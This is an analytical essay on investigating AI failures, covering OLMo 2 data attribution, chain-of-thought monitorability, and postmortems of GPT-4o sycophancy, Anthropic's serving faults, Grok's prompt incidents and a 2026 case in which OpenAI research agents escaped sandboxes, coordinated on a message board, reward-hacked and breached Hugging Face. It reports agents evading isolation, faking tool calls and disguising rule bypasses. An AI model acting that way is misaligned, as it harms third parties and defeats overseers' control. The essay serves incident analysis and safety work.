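*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that these rounding differences hardly affect tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but matter more between 0.2 and 0.8. They are therefore most likely to change an agent's behaviour where it was already close to choosing differently. Fixing the seed doesn't remove them, because a seed controls the random draws and not the arithmetic (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). A company that runs its own model can choose software that keeps the arithmetic constant, but this can make the model slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for its version.

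Exact repetition is useful for examining one failure closely, but not for estimating a failure rate, because 500 identical runs of one conversation provide no more information than a single run.

### Causes inside the model

If restoring the old model removes the failures, the cause lies somewhere in the differences between the two versions. The shop can't narrow it down further, but the model's developer can if it has kept its training records.

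One approach is to compare *checkpoints*, which are copies of a model saved during training. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studied a failure in OLMo 2, an open model whose developer publishes its training data and checkpoints. The model refused harmful requests but sometimes complied if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". Xiao and Aranguri tested 120 such prompts 100 times each. The model almost never complied at the checkpoint before preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two answers, but complied 7.63% of the time at the checkpoint after it. The comparison identifies the stage of training that introduced the behaviour, but not what in that stage caused it.

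Xiao and Aranguri then *traced the training data*, ranking the 378,341 pairs of answers used in preference training by how closely each pair's effect on the model's internal activity resembled the unwanted change. Many of the top-ranked pairs were wrongly labelled, with an answer that complied with a harmful request marked as better than a refusal. To test whether these pairs caused the behaviour, the researchers retrained the model without the top 30,000, which reduced harmful compliance to 2.86%. Removing 30,000 pairs at random reduced it only to 6.67%.

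Reversing the labels on the top 30,000 pairs worked even better, reducing compliance to 1.66%, 78% below the original rate. But a control that reversed 30,000 random labels also reduced compliance, to 4.96%, so a good part of the improvement did not depend on finding the right pairs.

This evidence is unusually strong because it comes from retraining. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) notes that nobody knows the true causes in real training data, so its tests use harmful examples that the researchers planted. However, Xiao and Aranguri studied only one behaviour in one family of models.

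A third approach is to *inspect internal representations*, the patterns of activity inside a model as it processes text. Xiao and Aranguri calculated the average difference in activity between harmful and harmless answers. When they added this pattern to the earlier checkpoint, which had never complied with their test prompts, its compliance rose to 29%. Compliance with harmful requests that lacked the extra instruction barely changed. This shows that the pattern is enough to produce the behaviour, but not that the finished model relies on it. A researcher could test this by suppressing the pattern in the finished model and checking whether the failures fall.

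Developers can also *examine reward signals*, the scores used in training to teach a model which answers are better. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation into why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as elsewhere. OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to be higher for answers containing either word.

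The reward applied only when the model was using the Nerdy prompt, but the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI tracked both conditions through training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each, which suggests that the habit had spread beyond the prompt. Examining a reward shows what training encouraged but doesn't prove that the reward caused the behaviour. OpenAI doesn't report retraining the model with only that reward removed, so its evidence is weaker than Xiao and Aranguri's. Still, the explanation is persuasive because it predicted where the habit would grow.

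### The model's own explanation

If asked why it split the refund, the agent may give an answer that has little to do with what produced the payments. The answer will probably be sensible, but the agent writes it after the event, much as another reader of the transcript might. The reasoning it wrote before acting, its chain of thought, is better evidence, though still not a direct record of the cause.

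Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it accurately describes the computation behind the answer, and *monitorable* if a reader can use it to work out what the model did or will do. Nobody can observe the computation directly, so tests of faithfulness rely on behaviour. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tests faithfulness by measuring how much reading a model's reasoning helps a second model predict the first model's answer to a slightly changed question. It tests monitorability by making an intervention that changes the model's answer and checking whether a monitor can detect the intervention's influence from the reasoning alone.

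Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which reasoning can be unfaithful:

- The model has already settled on an answer and writes a justification for it. Researchers can plant a hint that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it.
- Writing the text helps the model compute, but the words don't describe the computation. Researchers can alter the reasoning and see whether the answer suffers as expected.
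- The model encodes information in its choice of words. If rewording the text without changing its meaning makes the model do worse, the exact wording was carrying something.

No single test detects all three, and Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer publishes a full set.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's, mostly because it is shorter and sometimes almost empty. The difference largely disappears when the reasoning is longer, but not in every test. In one set of health questions, an inserted influence shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning contained what looked like an independent rationale. But Astra's final answers to those questions acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did, so an investigator should read both the reasoning and the final answers. In impossible coding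 tasks, Astra tended to describe a way around the rules as ordinary code organisation, while Sol wrote more openly that it was bypassing the constraint.

Astra can also shape its reasoning on request. When OpenAI told models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of passages between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary text, and the ability to disguise reasoning doesn't mean a model does so unprompted.

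Written reasoning is still useful. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read it did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions. An investigator should treat it as a good source of suspected causes. If the refund agent's reasoning cites the help page, replays with a corrected page should produce fewer requests for $750. If they don't, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete. The shop should test the page even if the reasoning never mentions it.

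### What a company that rents its model cannot test

The shop can only send text to its model and receive text back through an interface. It can still run the replays, component swaps and factorial tests, as long as the provider still offers the old model. It can't run tests that require checkpoints, rewards, training data or internal activity. Often it can't read the model's full reasoning either, because some providers show customers only a summary.

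| Question | What the shop can do | What it must ask the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model change? | Record the exact version and any identifier returned with each answer | A fixed version, a log of changes and notice before withdrawal |
| Does the old model fail less often? | Replay both versions while both are available | Continued access to the old version, or the provider's own replay results |
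| Did training cause the failure? | Show that the failure persists with a neutral prompt and no retrieved documents | A comparison of checkpoints, and a check of the relevant rewards and data |
| What did the model write before acting? | Read whatever reasoning the interface returns | A review of the full reasoning for the sessions involved |
| Did the provider's own filters play a part? | Look for unexplained refusals or altered answers | The filters' decisions and versions for those sessions |

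Some providers already supply some of the information in the first row. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns developers that identical requests may give different results over time, and offers a seed and a "system fingerprint" to help them track changes.

The full reasoning is harder to obtain. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give it only to qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers and independent evaluators, because competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information. A refund shop wouldn't qualify, but it could ask the provider to examine the reasoning and report back. It would then rely on the judgement of a company with an interest in the answer, so for a severe incident, an independent evaluator with access would be more credible. METR has read raw reasoning under agreed terms in a pilot assessment of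 several developers.

The shop is more likely to get a useful reply from the provider if its request is specific. If it writes only "Your model overpaid a customer", the provider may blame the shop's prompt. A better request includes the recorded input, the failure counts for both model versions and one question, such as whether the failure rate on that input rose during a particular stage of training. Even then, a provider may not do much for a small customer after an incident, so before launching the agent, the shop should get a contract that covers access to fixed model versions, notice before a version is withdrawn and help with investigations.

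## Three published analyses of deployed chatbots

Companies that train and run their own models can do most of the tests the refund shop can't, but they seldom publish the results. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each explained publicly why one of their chatbots had misbehaved or got worse. None of these failures started with a guardrail trigger, and user complaints helped expose all of them.

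### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to roll out a new version of GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. It was noticeably more *sycophantic* than the old one, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update violated written guidance in the company's Model Spec, which already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it.

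The rollout finished on Friday, and staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday they could tell that the model wasn't behaving as intended. They edited its system prompt late that night to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a five-day fault could reach many people.

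OpenAI trains each update with several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the model's behaviour. Engineers test many small adjustments separately, then combine them in one model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

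This would be an interaction like the one in the address leak. The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI calls it an early assessment and reports no experiment to support it. Testing every combination of the three changes would require eight trained models, and OpenAI published its account on 2 May, only days after the rollback. When it investigated ChatGPT's goblin mentions in 2026, it did measure which answers the suspected reward favoured.

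The account is more convincing on why nobody stopped the launch. Results generally looked good in evaluations on fixed sets of prompts and in the *A/B test*, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly tested for harm by malicious users rather than flattery of ordinary ones. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the users in the A/B test had liked it, and now says this was the wrong decision.

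The A/B test was a poor safeguard here because it measured nearly the same thing as the new reward. If people tend to approve of flattery, a model trained on their approval will also do well in a test that measures it. The testers' impressions were the only evidence that didn't share this bias.

### The disputed warning

The New York Times later reported a stronger version of the testers' objections. According to The Decoder's summary, the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, warned against the release because it found the new version too sycophantic, but management approved it to prioritise engagement. In Khaleej Times' reprint of the investigation, four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred this version and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI, however, says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" during hands-on testing and that some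 testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

The two versions call for different repairs. OpenAI mainly needed a test for the problem if nobody had named it. But if a team had named it and managers had overruled them, OpenAI needed to give somebody the authority to stop a launch. An outsider can't tell from these accounts which version is right, because the Times relied at least partly on employees' recollections and OpenAI was explaining its own mistake.

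An earlier sign of trouble came in March, when OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received an influx of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, according to *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), The Star's version of a Times article. The April rollback restored a version from March that was also sycophantic, The Decoder reports. OpenAI's account mentions neither the emails nor the restored version's sycophancy. An investigator who started the timeline on 24 April would miss both and would probably conclude that the rollback had solved the problem.

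OpenAI promised to treat concerns about hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, and to act on testers' impressions even when A/B results looked good. It also promised sycophancy evaluations before deployment, an optional early-testing phase for volunteers, and release notes that describe known limitations. These rules address the launch decision directly, whichever version of the testers' warning is true. They don't specify how strong testers' unease must be before OpenAI acts on it, or who judges that. In the earlier post, OpenAI promised to refine its training techniques to discourage sycophancy, but in the fuller account it didn't say whether it kept the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

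### Anthropic's three overlapping faults

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report worse answers. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic attributes the complaints to three faults in the systems that run the models and denies ever reducing quality because of demand or server load.

| Fault | Introduced | Requests affected on Anthropic's own service | Repair |
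|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour | Corrected routing from 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Some requests to Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, and to Sonnet 4 until 2 September | Rollback on 2 September |
| Compiler error | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) | Haiku 3.5 confirmed; Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 suspected | Rollback for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and Opus 3 on 12 September, then for Sonnet 4 as a precaution |

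The routing fault sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for very long inputs. It affected few requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made it much more common. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some were affected much more than others because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first.

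The corrupted output was easier to recognise. A faulty setting on servers with Google's AI chips (TPUs) occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the answer.

The error in the compiler, which translates a program into instructions for a particular chip, had a longer history. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that on TPUs the most probable token was sometimes dropped when the temperature was zero, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced the problem to a mismatch in numerical precision. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could produce different results for which token was most probable. The engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause.

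The workaround had also been hiding a different error, which made it a concealer in Wu's terms. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, but this method returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the error came and went depending on whether the engineers had debugging tools switched on. The engineers had found a real cause of the original symptom, which made it easy to assume that it was the only one.

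Anthropic's evidence for this cause is strong, because its engineers reduced the error to a short piece of code that gave wrong results on TPUs and correct ones on ordinary processors. The evidence that the error affected other models is weaker. Anthropic had user reports consistent with the error on Opus 3, and it could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4.

### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults

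Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a flawed answer could still pass an evaluation. Evaluation scores also varied a good deal by chance. For example, suppose that a test task fails 20% of the time on a healthy system and 30% of the time after misrouting (both rates are invented). If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall failure rate rises only to 20.08%. An engineer would need about two million runs before the change and two million after it for that gap to reach two standard errors. If 16% are misrouted, the rate rises to 21.6%, and about 5,000 runs before and 5,000 after would be enough.

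More runs would not help if the evaluation bypassed the routing that customers' requests go through. Anthropic now promises to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, which addresses this gap.

Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't examine the answers that people were complaining about. This makes intermittent faults particularly hard to diagnose, because they are hard to reproduce without the original request. Anthropic promised tools for investigating users' reports without weakening privacy, but didn't describe how they would work.

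The complaints were also confusing as a group, because each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms. When negative reports rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to that day's traffic change. Comparing the same prompts across platforms might have helped, though Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone tried it. If the prompts do worse on one platform than on another, the servers are a more likely cause than the model. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, and neither of the other faults affected those services.

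Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an entry in the company's public incident log, shows that on 12 September, 38 days after the routing fault began, the company announced repairs for all the causes it had identified. The postmortem followed on 17 September. It is unusually detailed about the code but doesn't estimate how much worse the answers became or how many requests the corrupted output and the compiler error affected.

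### A similar failure in 2026

Anthropic had a similar problem the following spring. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three unrelated changes to the coding agent, each of which affected different users at different times. The models were again unchanged. One change altered how much reasoning the agent did by default. Another, made on 26 March, was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive, according to the company's explanation (quoted in Willison, 2026). The third was an instruction to write less, which reduced the quality of the code.

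Anthropic says it began investigating in early March, that the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation, and that neither its evaluations nor its employees' use initially reproduced the problems. It had given much the same reasons in 2025. The new faults had different causes, so the earlier repairs hadn't failed. But Anthropic had also promised more sensitive evaluations, and those evidently didn't cover the way people use the coding agent. For example, an automated test that runs a task from start to finish would never leave a session idle for an hour.

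Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had fully documented the technical causes. That may well be true, but a full account of the bugs doesn't explain why the company twice took weeks to find them.

### Grok in May 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X when users tag it. On 14 May 2025, it began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. One user had asked about a baseball player's salary, and another about the changing name of a streaming service. A New York Times reporter, Aric Toler, was the first to document the pattern, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The episode lasted a few hours, as 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports.

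Two days later, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 in the morning. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists what xAI promised to do:

- publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that outsiders could comment on every change;
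- add checks so that employees couldn't edit the prompt without a review;
- set up a team to watch at all hours for bad answers that automated systems had missed.

xAI didn't identify the person, publish the added text or explain how the edit had bypassed the existing review. Its only evidence was its own statement. The cause it named fits the sudden, narrow change in behaviour, but an unauthorised edit is an event, and a useful analysis would explain what made the edit possible. The company had already had one warning. In February, Grok briefly disregarded sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's owner, and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved edit to the prompt.

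The promise to publish prompts also had a limit that was visible at the time. The Decoder cites tests from April in which Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed, so something other than the published prompt was probably influencing the answers. When someone asked xAI to disclose those other controls, the same co-founder replied "Good point".

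### Grok in July 2025

On 8 July, less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and gave detailed suggestions for breaking into a user's home. xAI published a longer explanation that Friday, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes it at length. xAI said that at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code that runs before the bot had accidentally added retired instructions to its prompt. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

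To find out which instructions mattered, xAI ran *ablations*, tests that remove parts of a system to see what changes. It identified three lines, which told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to imitate hateful posts in a thread when it should have refused. xAI deleted the old instructions, restructured the code and reran the threads that had set off the worst replies.

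This analysis is much better than the one from May because it names a mechanism, which the company tested by experiment. Some outside evidence also supports it. The blogger thezvi noted in *No, Grok, No* that all reports of extreme answers concerned the public bot and that the private version of Grok seemed unaffected, as one would expect if the fault lay in the bot's code and not in the underlying model. But xAI published no counts, so outsiders can't tell whether removing the three lines eliminated the bad replies or only made them rarer.

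The explanation also leaves out a deliberate change made a few days earlier. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI updated Grok's public prompt to say that it should not shy away from politically incorrect claims, according to Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025). The prompt also required Grok to substantiate such claims and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased (Fortune, 2025). NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line on 8 July but did not name it as a cause.

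The new public line and the old hidden ones were therefore probably active together for several hours. Either set might have been fairly harmless alone. xAI could have checked this with the same kind of two-by-two test that would solve the address leak, but it doesn't mention one in its statement. thezvi also collected antisemitic replies that preceded the worst posts. If any of them appeared before 11 pm on 7 July, the accidental update can't have caused them. xAI has an obvious interest in blaming an accident rather than a policy its owner had publicly promoted, so this gap weakens its account.

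### Why a second episode followed

The May safeguards covered unreviewed edits to the main prompt, which had caused the earlier failure. In July, the harmful text came from code that added instructions to that prompt. Those instructions weren't in the prompt published on GitHub, and a rule about editing the prompt might not apply to a change elsewhere in the code. xAI's statement doesn't explain why the retired instructions were still there, whether anyone reviewed the update, or whether xAI tested the complete bot before release.

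The monitoring team should have caught what the other checks missed. xAI says it observed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, but the bot kept running until about 3 pm, at least three hours later. It isn't clear whether the promised round-the-clock team existed by then. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), a group of US lawmakers asked xAI which checks it had actually introduced after May and whether it had followed a different process in July.

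In August, xAI's head of legal affairs answered a separate letter from members of the House of Representatives. Jewish Insider reports that she called the episode "a bug, plain and simple" and said xAI had added more testing before release. By then, xAI had already had to make further fixes. On 15 July, it explained that its newer model, Grok 4, had searched the internet when users asked for its surname and found the "MechaHitler" meme. The model also sometimes looked up what Musk thought when users asked for its opinion. Willison (2025) records that xAI responded by editing the prompt again.

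In March 2026, X began another investigation into racist and offensive posts by Grok, according to the OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026). The record shows that the wider problem persisted, but it doesn't establish a cause, so it would be wrong to conclude that the July repair had failed.

### How deep the analyses went

Leveson divides an accident into events, direct conditions and systemic causes, which is a convenient way to compare the accounts. Each company described the events. Anthropic gave the best evidence for the direct conditions, while OpenAI wrote most openly about a decision its own people got wrong. xAI said almost nothing about how it reviews changes, although in May it had named a failure of review as the cause.

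| Account | Evidence for the named causes | Did the fixes address them? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A plausible explanation of the rewards, with no experiment | The launch decision, yes; the rewards, unclear | The reported warnings before launch |
| Anthropic, August and September 2025 | Code that reproduces the compiler error; less for its effect on other models | Yes for each fault; only partly for slow detection | The size of the loss in quality |
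| xAI, May 2025 | The company's statement alone | Yes, but only for direct edits to the prompt | How the edit bypassed review |
| xAI, July 2025 | Ablations, without published counts | Yes for the retired instructions; xAI also promised more testing | The deliberate prompt change days earlier |

More technical detail didn't always make an analysis more useful. Anthropic explains the compiler error far more rigorously than OpenAI explains its rewards, but few other companies will encounter that error. Many companies train or select models on user approval, and they can learn from OpenAI's mistake without knowing exactly how much each reward contributed.

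Anthropic and xAI each repaired the faults they found, and then a similar failure occurred through a part of the system that the repair didn't cover. Anthropic could have stopped its inquiry at the compiler and xAI at the three lines, since each had found something it could change. But under the stopping rule proposed for the refund shop, the change should also prevent the failure when it starts in some other way. For xAI, that would mean checking the complete text that reaches the model after all the code has run. If nobody could bypass it, this check would have caught both the edited prompt in May and the retired instructions in July.

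## OpenAI's missed warnings before the Hugging Face breach

xAI's repair in May 2025 closed one route by which bad instructions could reach Grok and left another open. OpenAI did something similar in July 2026, but with agents that could look for the other route themselves.

The case arose during OpenAI's internal training and testing, not in a customer product, and OpenAI reports no effect on customers' data or services. On 8 July, agents taking a cybersecurity test began to escape their isolated environment and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they took control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied some private data and code. OpenAI's staff had already noticed related behaviour three times, in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July.

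### From the first message to the breach

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't intend to release. Many of the agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they shared an internal service that supplied software packages. On 12 May, an agent that couldn't find a file left a note in this service asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, until they were using the service as a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, a shared login from OpenAI let them do this without breaking into anything.

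By 26 May, agents were also using the service to reach the internet. The table lists the warnings in order, from the first note to the public disclosure.

| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message | None known |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response don't learn of it |
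| 27 June | A security tool flags unusual network activity, and responders trace it to agents in a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| 4 July | Heavy use by agents makes the package service unavailable | Staff begin to restore it |
| 5 July | Responders find signs of an intruder with administrator control of the service | They open a security incident and take the service offline |
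| 6–7 July | | A rebuilt service goes online, and the tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new board | None known |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None known |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident | The next day, OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert reports unusual use of internal accounts | Responders begin stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
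| 20 July | Logins among the agents' files match ones that Hugging Face has already replaced | OpenAI tells Hugging Face, and discloses its role publicly on 21 July |

Agents triggered the alert on 19 July by turning to OpenAI's own systems. Those actions were not part of the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier. Nobody at OpenAI had knowingly stopped that attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, but couldn't establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

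### What the 5 July responders did not know

When the responders examined the failed package service, they found an unauthorised user account, extra software and altered settings. This looked like an ordinary security breach, and they repaired it as one. They removed the shared login from new work, blocked the route the agents had used to gain administrator control, restricted the requests that agents could make and told the service's developer about the flaw. The rebuild also erased the message board, which OpenAI describes as a "side effect".

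OpenAI says the leaders responsible for this response did not know about the board or see the importance of the agents' communication. Others in the company did know about the board, since a team had seen it in late May and the responders on 27 June had found agents using it. If the leaders had known, they would have had to explain why agents in separate sandboxes were helping one another break the rules. A flaw in the login system let the agents gain control, but it does not explain why they were trying to.

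The repair therefore left most of the cause in place. Agents still shared a service that could itself reach the internet, and their test still contained tasks that no model had ever solved. OpenAI notes that the agents behind the next board came from a model it had trained while the first board and the internet access existed, so the model had probably learned the habit in training, which deleting the messages couldn't undo.

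On 6 July, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, but that was far too few to show that the repair worked. The earliest agents in Wijk and colleagues' records started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. OpenAI's logs show agents on the internet again roughly three hours later, at 00:06 on 8 July, and they had a new message board that afternoon.

The decision on 27 June is harder to explain, because those responders knew about the board and knew that agents were using the package service to reach other parts of the network. Under the triage rule proposed for the refund shop, a system's own attempt at a serious forbidden action opens an incident even if a guardrail stops it, and here no guardrail had stopped the agents. OpenAI hasn't published the responders' reasons. One guess is that they had grown used to agents that cheat on tests, much as NASA's engineers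 grew used to damaged seals.

### Why the agents behaved this way

OpenAI identified four patterns of behaviour behind the breach. A main driver was *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. The agents also persisted with tasks that appeared impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another.

When OpenAI searched its old training records for these patterns, it found that training had rewarded some of them. In one task, an agent had to give a post a particular time on a test website that offered no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and was rewarded. Probing of this kind became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model in the attack. The rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly the same, but serious cases, such as sharing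 data with other agents, rose sharply.

One exchange shows most clearly how agents adopted goals. An agent wrote in its reasoning that its instructions didn't cover Hugging Face's systems, and it held off running code there. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. Some agents declined to take part.

The test, called ExploitGym, asks a model to use a known software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident came from those 198. The comparison is stark when worked out per task:

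> (0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as one that some model had solved. But unsolved tasks also keep agents running longer, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work. The figures don't show how much of the difference came from the extra time. Letting agents stop and report a broken task would help either way.

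OpenAI's evidence about training is weaker. It shows that the behaviour increased while training rewarded it, but OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model without those rewards to see whether the behaviour disappears. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR would like investigators to have enough access to search training data for similar incidents and run ablations on it.

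### Safeguards that were not running

OpenAI had disabled some safeguards for the test, because testers can't measure what a model is capable of if it refuses dangerous requests. The agents ran without the classifiers, system prompts and automatic review of actions that OpenAI uses in its products. After the breach, the company built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. That rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software of a production system.

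This is good news for customers if it holds up. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and publishes no counts, and its use of "can" suggests that 100-fold is the best result rather than the typical one. The drop also comes from what surrounds the model. The model still has the tendency, so a developer who runs it with a bare prompt may see the behavior again.

OpenAI did not run chain-of-thought monitors on these tests, although it already ran them on many training runs and on most internal coding. This was a different kind of omission, since a monitor that only reads an agent's reasoning doesn't lower the agent's score.

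The staff who investigated the alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, let the test continue. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have given more than a day's warning, but another alert would have prevented the attack only if the person who received it had stopped the agents. The new monitoring therefore depends heavily on the new rules for responding to alerts.

### What OpenAI changed

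During the emergency, OpenAI removed the package service from the research environment, blocked ExploitGym from running and locked away the main model involved. It also delayed some of its largest training runs. The longer-term plan, published on 26 August, covers four areas.

| Area | Main changes | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol; for the stronger Astra class, also for all other use with tools | No monitor read the agents' reasoning in these tests |
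| Isolation | Virtual machines for risky code, two independent layers of network control, and no direct or indirect internet access for high-risk work beyond a controlled cache | A shared service gave agents a way out |
| Training | Rewards for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely; exercises in distrusting unauthorised instructions; set thresholds for intervening in a training run | Earlier training had rewarded probing and cheating |
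| Escalation | Defined triggers, such as unauthorised coordination between agents; named teams that must respond; clear authority to stop and restart work | Warnings didn't reach the people who led the response |

The isolation and training changes are much more fundamental than the July rebuild, because they should still help if agents find a different service to misuse. The escalation rules, including the 30-minute limit on doubtful alerts, most directly address what went wrong in June. With a written trigger for unauthorised coordination, the on-call staff wouldn't have had to decide for themselves whether a message board was serious.

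Much of this work was unfinished in August. OpenAI lists the measures under "Changes made", but describes several as tools it is developing and says the escalation protocol "will" set triggers and responsibilities.

The plan also doesn't mention checking tests for impossible tasks before running them. This is difficult because it isn't always clear whether a software flaw can be exploited, and some of the 198 tasks may be very hard rather than impossible. Very hard tasks are worth keeping because a model that suddenly solves one has gained an important ability. But OpenAI could give agents less time on tasks that no model has solved and watch those runs more closely.

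### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

OpenAI also invited researchers from two AI safety organisations to study the agents' behaviour: Wijk and Cotra from METR, and Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises in late July and August and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. The researchers found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

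OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the late-May observation. The agreed questions concerned what the agents did and why. The researchers did not assess the training, the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. Their work is therefore an independent account of the agents' behaviour, but not of how OpenAI handled the warnings.

Within that scope, they differ from OpenAI in several places.

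| Question | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Why did agents attack Hugging Face? | Mainly to find solutions to their tasks | Mainly to learn how the automatic grader worked |
| Did agents alter the records? | No attempt that it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read | About 7% of the transcripts contain faked tool calls, all of them small in scale |
| How many tasks were impossible? | No model had solved 22% | An estimated 30–40% were impossible by the intended method |

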